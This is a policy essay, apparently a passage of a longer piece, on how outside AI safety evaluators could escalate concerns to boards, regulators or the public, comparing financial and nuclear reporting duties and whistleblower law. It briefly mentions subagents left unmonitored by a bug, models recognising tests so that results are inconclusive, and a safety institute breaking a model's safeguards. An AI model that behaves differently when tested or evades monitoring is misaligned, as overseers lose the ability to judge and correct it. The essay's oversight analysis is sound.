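Another bug left subagents, the helpers that an AI agent starts to do part of its work, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR found it. That was a good response, but METR's public report describes no formal route it could have used if Anthropic had refused. Such a quick fix was also easy for Anthropic to agree to. METR might have needed a formal route if it had asked for something harder to accept, such as delaying a model until METR could finish an inconclusive test.

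A developer can instead make a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. This fits easily into existing management and keeps a concern from staying with the team whose work the evaluator has criticised. But the employee may have reasons to play down a difficult finding, or too little influence to make the company act when acting is expensive.

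Recent reporting about OpenAI suggests this weakness is real. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing of models, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. Those concerns came from employees, but a safety officer who passed on an outsider's warning could meet the same resistance.

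If managers cannot or will not respond, an evaluator can escalate the concern to an oversight body, such as the board. This works only if the body is independent enough to disagree with management and has the power to make the company act. The evaluator also has to know that managers have failed to act. One who leaves after three weeks may not find out until the next visit, and METR's follow-up at Anthropic was only tentative. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessments partly because evaluators can check whether the company has fixed what they found.

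Finally, the evaluator could send a government body a report with few redactions. The contract could specify how serious a concern must be, which body would receive the report and what the evaluator would still have to leave out. Charnock and colleagues suggest this route could be limited to particularly serious cases, such as possible breaches of the law or imminent threats to safety. A government may be able to investigate and order changes even if the developer disputes the findings. But the developer would face more legal, regulatory and reputational risk, and might prefer not to invite evaluators who could report it.

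### What the proposal recommends now, and what it leaves for later

Charnock and colleagues favour a tiered process in which significant concerns go to the senior safety employee, particularly serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body, and exceptional ones to government. At each stage, the developer would have a chance to fix the problem before anyone outside heard of it. The developer would also say publicly which of the evaluators' recommendations it had accepted and why it had declined others, and publish regular progress updates.

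The paper's recommendations for immediate adoption include escalation to the board but not to government. It lists escalation to government among the improvements that should follow, as a backstop for serious concerns that the board or another oversight body has failed to address. Developers and evaluators could start work on this now, but the paper acknowledges that it may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary.

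The paper says that which criteria should trigger escalation is an important design question, but does not examine it. This omission matters for inconclusive results, because a developer could argue that a question left open by an unfinished test is not a "concern" and that the board need not hear about it.

The paper also recommends that developers grant evaluators' requests for relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they give the evaluator that reason. This recommendation partly fills this gap, because an evaluator whose request is refused then has something definite to escalate.

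Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a company monitors all its internal agents, but the company withholds the logs of one system. Even without evidence that agents are misbehaving there, the evaluator can report that it asked for the logs, that the company refused, and why the stated reason seems inadequate. The safety officer could release the logs the same day, and the board could overrule an officer who refused, without either first having to decide whether the agents were dangerous.

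Escalation is less helpful when a test is inconclusive because the model can recognise that it is being tested. The board cannot order evaluators to get an answer if nobody knows how to get one. It can only restrict the model, delay it or accept the risk, and to choose, it needs some idea of how large the risk might be.

### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 have already promised to create part of this route. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general. President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.) Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

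- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

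The companies already had several of these practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The board committee is the most relevant to escalation because it gives an outside evaluator a regular route to directors. If companies implement it as written, a manager could not keep an auditor's report from the board.

The route still has gaps. The auditor judges whether the company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The committee must ensure that the company fixes "identified issues", and a question the auditor could not answer may not count as one. None of the four layers includes a report to government, so an auditor who thought the committee had failed would have no one else to report to under the accord.

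The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
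| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The commitment to a board meeting is weaker than the others because the companies promise only that they "will aim" to hold it by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who started on January 1 would have 19 working days before the end of the month, and the standards for the controls might not exist until the last of those days. The first committee meetings may therefore have little from outside auditors to discuss.

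A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, though Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes. Duball also cites Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers would reduce the risks.

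Pascal's criticism is strongest when acting on a warning would seriously hurt a company's business, which is also when escalation matters most. For routine matters, public dates may be enough to embarrass a company that ignores them. But the roadmaps are the only thing the companies have clearly promised to announce, so outsiders may not learn what the auditors could not check or how the committees responded.

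### Who could receive a concern

An evaluator would ideally take its concern to someone who can delay a release, understands the evidence, can keep it secret and accepts reports from outside evaluators. The table compares seven possible recipients.

| Recipient | Power to delay a release | Technical skill | Ability to keep secrets | Channel for evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Yes, unless a controlling shareholder objects | Varies | Strong | Auditors' reports, at companies that signed the accord |
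| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Some expert members | Strong | Transluce's unredacted report |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only indirectly, by choosing directors | Varies | Strong | Apparently none |
| CAISI (US) | No | Strong | Strong, though other agencies may see the evidence | Apparently none for private evaluators |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Strong | Strong | Working contacts but apparently no formal channel |
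| EU AI Office | Yes, in the EU and after legal steps | Growing | Legal duty of confidentiality | Complaint and whistleblower tools |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No | Limited | Partial | Public reporting system, for incidents only |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to meeting all four conditions. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Its chair at the time was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and its members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It will receive Transluce's unredacted report, so if an evaluator could not rule out a danger in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the concern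 would at least reach people with the power to act on it.

In 2023, Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of people with no financial stake in the company who elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The first trustees included one AI alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, and leaders of charities and of the research institute RAND. Charnock and colleagues name the Trust as a possible recipient of serious concerns. But electing directors is a slow remedy if the company plans to release a model next week. An urgent concern would be better sent to the board, with a copy to the trustees so that they could judge how the directors responded.

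CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models themselves, so they could probably tell whether a gap in an evaluator's evidence was serious, but they cannot order a developer to act on it. When Anthropic declined to submit a model before release in September, the British institute had to wait until the model was on sale. The federal review framework created in June is also voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Either institute could still ask the developer for better access, or test the model itself if the developer agreed. A private evaluator would usually need the developer's permission before showing either institute confidential evidence.

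The EU AI Office can do more, since it can eventually restrict a model's sale, and evaluators already have a way to contact it. Its powers are most useful for models on the European market, so they might be less help to an evaluator worried about a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices.

California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to postpone a model's release. The largest developers must send it summaries of the risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, as are reports of critical safety incidents. An evaluator's own account would be a useful check on the developer's summary, particularly if the summary left out an inconclusive test, but the agency's system for reports from the public covers only incidents.

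### Whether boards would act

A board may have the legal power to stop a release and still not use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. An evaluator's warning did not cause that dispute, but directors elsewhere may have concluded that they can lose their seats by confronting a popular chief executive.

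Ownership can weaken a board too. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could vote out directors who blocked one of its models against his wishes. Even at Anthropic, under the arrangements the company described in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Company law gives directors some reason to take a written warning seriously. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore signs of a grave safety problem. After two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's current and former directors settled such a case in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. An evaluator's report would make it harder for directors to claim they had not been warned. But a statement that the evaluator could not rule out a danger would be weaker evidence than a definite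 finding. These suits also mainly compensate the company rather than the people it has harmed.

A board risks little by telling managers to extend a test by two weeks, but it may well refuse if an evaluator asks it to cancel the company's most important product because of an uncertain danger. Concerns of that kind are the most likely to need to go to a government.

### Whether governments could act, or would want to

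In the United States, it is unclear which part of the government would respond. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that later agreed on the accord's deadlines. *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that its powers were unclear at its creation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That request went to developers and concerned incidents, so it gave outside evaluators no obvious way to report a gap in the evidence.

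The task force's leadership also shows how government interests could differ from an evaluator's. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, is one of the vice chairs (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A consumer regulator might want a company to withdraw a model that is unusually good at hacking, while an intelligence agency might want to use it.

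Under the June framework, national security agencies could already get early access to the most capable hacking models. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). An evaluator who sent a warning through such a process might never learn whether officials had acted on it, kept it for their own use or set it aside.

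Political ties are another concern. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The donation doesn't show that officials would ignore a warning about OpenAI, but it makes it harder for the public to trust a secret decision to do nothing.

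An evaluator could depend less on any one government by sending the same report to two, for example to CAISI, which has the technical staff, and the EU AI Office, which has some legal power. But each extra recipient increases the chance of a leak, and the dispute over whether Washington or London should test Anthropic's model first suggests that governments may not welcome sharing this role. A developer would also be less willing to sign a contract that let the evaluator share its secrets with several countries.

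### Whether developers would agree

Developers can refuse an escalation clause, or refuse to host evaluators at all. While assessments are voluntary, a company that lets evaluators take concerns to government exposes itself to investigations that its more secretive competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues warn that this kind of imbalance could reduce the number of developers willing to take part, or the depth of access they allow. An evaluator who insisted on the clause might therefore be denied access and have no findings to escalate.

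The objection has less force against escalation to the board. The accord's signatories have already agreed that outside auditors will report to a committee of directors, so an evaluator's request for the same right adds little. Ideally, the contract would state that the right covers questions the evaluator could not answer as well as problems it found. A developer would have trouble justifying a decision to hide such questions from its own directors.

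A narrower clause about government could permit, but not require, the evaluator to report to a single named agency, and only if the board had not replied to a written warning of imminent danger. A developer might accept this more readily than a general right to contact officials. But a narrower clause is also less likely to cover an inconclusive result, because an evaluator who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous will struggle to show that the danger is imminent.

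The deadline for hiring auditors may temporarily improve evaluators' bargaining position, because six companies have to appoint an auditor by December 31 and few organisations are qualified to do the work. If the leading evaluators all refused to sign without an escalation clause, companies that wanted a well-known auditor would have to accept the clause. But a company could still meet the deadline by hiring an auditor that had never asked for one.

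## The view that the law should oblige evaluators to report

A law could require every evaluator to report serious concerns to a public authority. A developer would then gain nothing by choosing a less demanding evaluator, and an evaluator that insisted on reporting would not lose work to one that kept quiet. Financial auditors and suppliers to nuclear plants already have duties of this kind, but the main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not impose one on evaluators.

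### What a legal duty adds to a contract

An evaluator's contract can forbid it from showing confidential evidence to a government, but a statute can override the contract. Under British audit law, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, an auditor who reports irregularities to the authorities in good faith does not breach "any contractual or legal restriction on disclosure of information". A developer could not get around a similar rule for AI evaluators by writing a stricter confidentiality clause.

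A legal duty also makes it easier to report a client without ruining the relationship. METR admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations had influenced some judgement calls in its report on OpenAI. Under such a duty, an evaluator could tell the developer that the law required it to report, and the developer could not expect a rival evaluator with the same duty to be more accommodating.

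Much of the benefit of a duty to report may come before anyone reports anything. In 2014 the SEC, the US securities regulator, argued that the duty gives auditors "additional leverage" to make managers correct illegal acts. Similarly, an AI company might open its files to evaluators if it knew that they would have to report a refusal to a regulator within days.

The reports can stay confidential. The SEC keeps auditors' notices non-public to the same extent and for as long as its own investigative records. Charnock and colleagues already suggest that developers who host evaluators should have clear procedures for legally required disclosures.

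Three existing duties show how such a law could work. They differ most in how they treat an auditor or supplier that does not yet know whether anything is wrong.

### Section 10A: from managers to the SEC

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act applies to the auditors of companies with publicly traded securities in the United States. Congress added it in 1995. According to the text in the U.S. Code, the duty begins when an auditor becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred", even if the act seems too small to affect the accounts. The auditor then has to follow these steps:

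1. It works out whether an illegal act is likely and how the act could affect the accounts. As soon as practicable, it informs managers and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
2. It reports its conclusions to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, if neither managers nor directors have put things right in good time, and if it expects this failure to justify a non-standard audit report or its own resignation.
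3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign instead, but it must still send the report by the same deadline.

If an auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the SEC should therefore know by Wednesday. Private parties cannot sue an auditor over what it states in its report to the SEC, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

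Missing evidence does not start this process. An auditor who cannot see a company's sales records has a scope limitation, but that alone is not information that anyone has broken the law. A refusal to hand over records might count as such information if other signs also pointed to a crime.

Another US rule comes closer to covering an inconclusive result. A company must notify the SEC when its auditor resigns or is dismissed. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) explains that this notice must disclose any disagreement over the scope of the audit, and whether the auditor had warned that the audit needed to be significantly wider and the company had not allowed it. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the federal government for Congress.) When GAO wrote, the company had five business days to file the notice. But the rule applies only if the auditor leaves, and the company files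 the notice, not the auditor.

### British bank auditors: when missing evidence is enough

Britain imposes a broader duty on the auditors of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The rules are in HM Treasury's *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001* (2001). Auditors report to whichever regulator is responsible: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Prudential Regulation Authority or the Bank of England. They must do so if they reasonably believe any of the following:

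- The firm may have broken a rule, and the breach may matter to the regulator in deciding whether to use its powers.
- What they know may matter to the regulator in deciding whether the firm still meets the conditions for doing business.
- The firm may be unable to stay in business.

The word "may" in each of these keeps the threshold low. An older auditing standard from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) similarly requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a matter is or may be significant to the regulator.

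Auditors must also report in two other situations, even if they suspect nothing. The first is when they cannot state that the accounts give a true and fair view, including when they disclaim an opinion for lack of evidence. The second is when they have to record certain problems in the audit report, including a failure to obtain all the information and explanations they believed they needed. So if a bank withholds important records from its auditor, the auditor will probably have to tell the regulator.

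Of the three duties, this is the closest to what an AI evaluator would need. The evaluator would only have to show that it could not reach a conclusion, or that it had not received information it needed, rather than that a model was dangerous.

The weak point is timing, because the Regulations set no deadline and an auditor may not learn until the end of its work that it cannot give an opinion. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FCA's *Letter to FS auditors on reporting obligations* said that auditors had not always passed on information promptly. A delay of a few months might be tolerable for a bank's annual accounts, but an AI company could release several models in that time.

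The duty continues after an auditor's appointment ends, even if the auditor resigns, according to *Auditors' obligations to report to the FCA* by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. Parliament has provided for the Regulations to be revoked eventually as it replaces EU-derived financial law. But in April 2025, Regulation Tomorrow's *Auditing FCA/PRA regulated firms*, a law firm's guide, still treated them as a source of auditors' duties.

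### Nuclear suppliers: a deadline for unfinished evaluations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most precise rules on what a company must do when it cannot finish an evaluation. They appear in the Code of Federal Regulations as Part 21 of the NRC's regulations, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977). Part 21 binds companies that build, own or run nuclear facilities and those that supply "basic components", which are parts that matter to safety. Safety-related testing, inspection and analysis associated with those parts also count as basic components, even if someone other than the manufacturer does the work, so an outside testing laboratory can have duties of its own.

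When a company finds a "deviation", a departure from the technical requirements for a part, it has 60 days to evaluate whether the deviation could create a "substantial safety hazard", a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. If it could, the company must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation. That person then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report.

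Two further rules apply when the company does not know whether the deviation is dangerous. If it cannot finish the evaluation within 60 days, it must send the NRC a written interim report by then, describing the deviation and stating when the evaluation will be complete. If a supplier decides that it is not capable of doing the evaluation, it must tell the affected customers within five working days so that they can do it.

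Suppose a small laboratory finds that a batch of valves is made of the wrong steel but lacks the equipment to test how they behave under pressure. Once it recognises that it cannot run the test, it must inform the plants that bought the valves within five working days, without first proving that any valve could fail. Similarly, AI evaluators often see odd behaviour that only the developer has the tools to investigate.

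The rules still require a report only when somebody has noticed a deviation. A laboratory that ran out of time and saw nothing wrong would have nothing to report. The 60 days also start only when the company completes the paperwork that first identifies the deviation, so a company that is slow to finish the paperwork has longer to report.

| | Section 10A | British bank auditors | Part 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
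| Trigger | Information that someone may have broken the law | A possible breach of rules, doubt about the firm's survival or fitness to operate, or an auditor's inability to approve the accounts | A departure from technical requirements that could create a substantial safety hazard |
| Recipient | Managers, then the board, then the SEC | The financial regulators | The NRC, or customers if the supplier cannot do the evaluation |
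| Deadline | One business day for the board, then one for the auditor | None fixed | 60 days to finish the evaluation or send an interim report |
| Is missing evidence enough? | No | Yes, if the auditor needed it | Only if the company has already found a deviation |

The differences would matter in the cases AI evaluators have met. UK AISI broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and could not verify OpenAI's fix. A rule modelled on Part 21 would have required it to report that fault, while one modelled on section 10A would have required a report only if the fault also suggested that OpenAI had broken a law. Only the British approach would require a report from an evaluator who had just a week with a model and saw nothing unusual.

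### How often auditors have used section 10A

Auditors rarely send reports to the SEC under section 10A. The SEC had received six by mid-December 1999, according to GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), and GAO counted 29 by May 15, 2003. The rate rose from between one and two a year to about seven. By comparison, companies filed about 2,800 notices of a change of auditor in fiscal year 2002. GAO's count is more than 20 years old, and outsiders cannot easily update it because the reports are confidential.

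The number may be low because the duty works as a deterrent. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants told GAO that managers or directors, often with their lawyers, usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it. The SEC then receives no report, because section 10A requires one only if the company fails to act. The SEC's remark about leverage fits this explanation.

The other explanation is that auditors avoid reporting. They can decide that an illegal act is not material, or accept a weak remedy from managers. GAO noted that by the end of 1999 the SEC had found seven more cases in which an auditor might have been required to report to it. Three became enforcement cases, and the SEC saw no sign of reportable illegal acts in the other four. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report. Six had ended in settlements, and in five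 of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC.

So the SEC had accused auditors of failing to report about once for every four reports it received, and it could count only the failures it discovered. Some auditors clearly stayed silent. But the accountants' explanation could be right about most cases, because nobody outside the companies knows how many problems managers fixed after a private warning. If lawmakers copied section 10A for AI, they could reduce this uncertainty by requiring evaluators to publish how many concerns they raised with boards each year and how many the boards resolved.

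The reports that did arrive often had consequences. SEC officials told GAO that they investigated all 29. By May 2003 the SEC had brought actions against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. In some of those 11, the company had made changes that satisfied the SEC. By contrast, developers publicly documented a response to only about one in seven of the significant findings in the Belfer Center study. The comparison is loose, because a section 10A report concerns a probable breach of the law. But such a report goes to an agency that can investigate and punish the company, and most published AI evaluations do not.

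### Illinois makes audits compulsory

The AI law closest to this view is Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). It is the first US state law to require AI developers to hire independent auditors, an obligation with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

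The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its audit requirement applies to developers of the most computationally demanding models if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, such a developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the Act's main safety provisions. These require the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

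The auditor gets stronger rights than most invited evaluators have today. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and may forbid notes and copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

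But the Act does not require the auditor to contact the state. The auditor delivers its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. The developer must describe the nature of its redactions and justify them, as far as it can without revealing what they protect. The Act's penalties for failing to have an audit or to report an incident, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to developers. If an auditor discovered a serious danger in March and finished its report in December, the Act's audit provisions would not require it to warn the state in between.

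The Act also gives an auditor no explicit way to record that it could not reach a conclusion. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. Because the Act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, an auditor that lacked essential evidence could probably disclaim an opinion, as a financial auditor would. If the developer had withheld the evidence, the attorney general could argue that the developer had not obtained the audit the law requires.

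The auditor also checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, which is a narrower question than whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside testers two weeks with each new model, and does so. The auditor would have to report that the developer had complied, even if the testers had found two weeks too short to rule anything out.

A small amendment could bring SB 315 much closer to the British duty by requiring auditors to send the attorney general a short notice whenever a developer withheld necessary material or the auditor could not reach a conclusion. Illinois already has some of the legal provisions this would need, because the Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public records requests.

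### California, Congress and Britain

California considered compulsory audits before Illinois did. Its SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, publish a redacted version of the report and send a copy to the attorney general. The bill would have forbidden auditors to knowingly misrepresent anything material in their reports, but it would not have required them to alert the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings.

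California legislators revived the idea in an earlier draft of SB 53, which would have required annual audits from 2030, but they removed that clause before passing the bill. Another Californian bill from 2025, SB 813, proposed a voluntary scheme in which the state would approve private bodies to certify developers. Before its successful bill, the Illinois General Assembly considered the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which would have required an outside auditor to report each year on whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol.

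On September 29, 2026, the same day six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, opponents blocked a federal bill for mandatory safety reviews. A federal law could still replace much of the Illinois law, SB 315. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, if the state finds that those rules meet its conditions, which include equivalent independent audits.

The British government argued against mandatory testing in December 2026. Labour, the governing party, had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The voluntary approach has worked well for Britain at times, and UK AISI has built expertise that few governments can match. Companies might also share less with a testing body that could compel them, especially information beyond the legal minimum.

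But UK AISI relied on goodwill, so it had no remedy in September when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model before release. A British law could not easily have forced an American company to hand over a model before releasing it in the United States, but it could have made testing a condition of selling the model in Britain.

Parliament could also make reporting compulsory without making testing compulsory. Developers could still refuse a test, but anyone who did test a model would have to report missing evidence. This would cost the government little, but like a duty to publish, it could make developers more reluctant to volunteer for tests unless audits were compulsory too. Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits.

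### Whether AI has the standards such a duty needs

The technology trade group Chamber of Progress called the Illinois audit requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless supported the bill.

The trade group has a point. Section 10A depends on laws that define illegal acts, British auditors work from accounting rules, and Part 21 relies on written specifications for each nuclear part, but no comparable document defines a safe AI model. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors "nascent", and note that developers can substantially influence what an assessment covers and what the assessor publishes. Two competent evaluators could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether they had to report it, and a court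 would have little basis for punishing either.

SB 315 partly solves this problem by making a developer's own safety framework legally binding. An auditor can compare what the developer did with what it promised, and a departure from the framework would be an illegal act in roughly the sense of section 10A. But because the developer writes the framework, a cautious developer could face more reports than a careless one that promised little.

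The objection is much weaker against a duty to report missing evidence. An evaluator doesn't need to define a safe model to report that it asked for a model's chain of thought and did not get it. It must still judge whether the evidence was necessary, but British law already relies on auditors to make the same judgement to the best of their "knowledge and belief". An AI law could reduce disagreement by listing the kinds of access that evaluators should normally have, drawing on the EU Code or AEF-1.

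A duty with a low threshold might still produce too many reports. Banks and other businesses in Britain must report suspicions of money laundering, and the authorities receive more than 800,000 reports a year, far more than they can investigate closely. Businesses have an incentive to over-report, because they can be prosecuted for reporting too little but risk little by reporting too much. AI evaluators would have a similar incentive to report every small gap.

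The numbers would be far smaller for AI, however. The Belfer Center researchers found 449 evaluation reports over three and a half years, or about 130 a year. If each had come with a notice of missing evidence, a regulator would have received two or three a week. A small technical staff could read them all, but might start to ignore them if nearly every one contained the same complaint about time.

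Lawmakers also do not have to wait until the standards are complete. Section 10A came into force in 1996, six years before Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which now sets standards for the auditors of US public companies and inspects their work. The accountants' institute issued a more demanding standard on detecting fraud in 2002. The precedent is imperfect because auditors already had decades of accounting rules behind them in 1996, but it suggests that a duty can start with a narrow trigger and become stricter as the profession develops.

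Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. Such a body could decide which gaps in the evidence were serious enough to report, so evaluators would not have to guess how a court might later rule.

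A duty on the evaluator as an organisation may not help if its managers decide that a concern is too small to report. Section 10A places its duty on the audit firm, not on the firm's staff. SB 315 gives individuals some protection by amending the Illinois Whistleblower Act to forbid employers from retaliating against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new Act. This appears to cover an auditor's staff as well as a developer's, but an inconclusive result is not in itself a violation. Under Part 21, individual directors and responsible officers are liable to a civil penalty if they knowingly fail to notify the NRC. That gives senior people a personal reason to speak up, but the person who first sees a problem in a model's transcripts will seldom be a director.

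## The view that individual evaluators need a protected right to report

An evaluator's managers may keep quiet about a concern even when a contract or a law gives them a way to raise it. They may think the evidence is too weak, or worry about losing access to the developer's next model. Some people therefore argue that the person who saw the problem must be free to report it to an authority without losing their job or being sued. The legal term for such a report is a protected disclosure.

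On this view, evaluators should be free to report but not required to. A legal duty is hard to justify because a penalty for silence would encourage over-reporting, and because the person who first notices a problem is often junior and sees only part of the evidence. A right lets evaluators decide for themselves, weighing the evidence against the personal consequences of reporting.

### The Right to Warn letter and its successors

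The current debate began with OpenAI's contracts. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). The terms would have barred them indefinitely from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million in equity at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

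In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that bar criticism over risks, set up a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and accept public disclosure if that process failed.

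The letter is partly out of date, since the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 now regulate some of those risks. It was also about employees of AI companies, not outside evaluators. But its main complaint still applies when an evaluation is inconclusive, because a developer that refuses an evaluator's request for access usually breaks no law.

Bullock and Arnold give an example of dangerous conduct that may be legal. A company's own tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. It is highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal in the United States, so an employee who warned a government agency might have no legal recourse if the company fired them. Courts can take years to settle such questions. The file-sharing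 service Napster started in 1999, and the law on its successors was unclear until a Supreme Court ruling in 2005.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises staff at frontier AI companies, has pressed for better protection since then. Insiders told it in a 2025 survey that they wanted a specialised place to take concerns. Its founder, Karl Koch, and two other writers reviewed the pending US bills in August 2026. They welcomed the bills but objected that they cover only people paid by a company. Academics and other unpaid outsiders who test models would have no protection, even though a developer can cut off their access if they find something inconvenient.

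### Whether the law protects an evaluator's employee

Suppose a researcher works for an evaluator that is testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer refuses to show the model's chain of thought, and the researcher thinks the test cannot rule out a catastrophe without it. Her managers decide not to pursue the matter, so she tells a public authority.

If an evaluator reports a risk, her employer could dismiss her. The developer could also sue her for breach of confidence, bar her from its offices or stop working with her employer. Most whistleblower laws bind only the employer, so they would not stop the developer.

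| Law | Does it cover her? | Is the refused access enough? | Who may receive her report? | Is she protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, against both organisations, if EU law governs her contract | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Her employer, authorities and the AI Office, and the public in limited cases | **Unsettled** |
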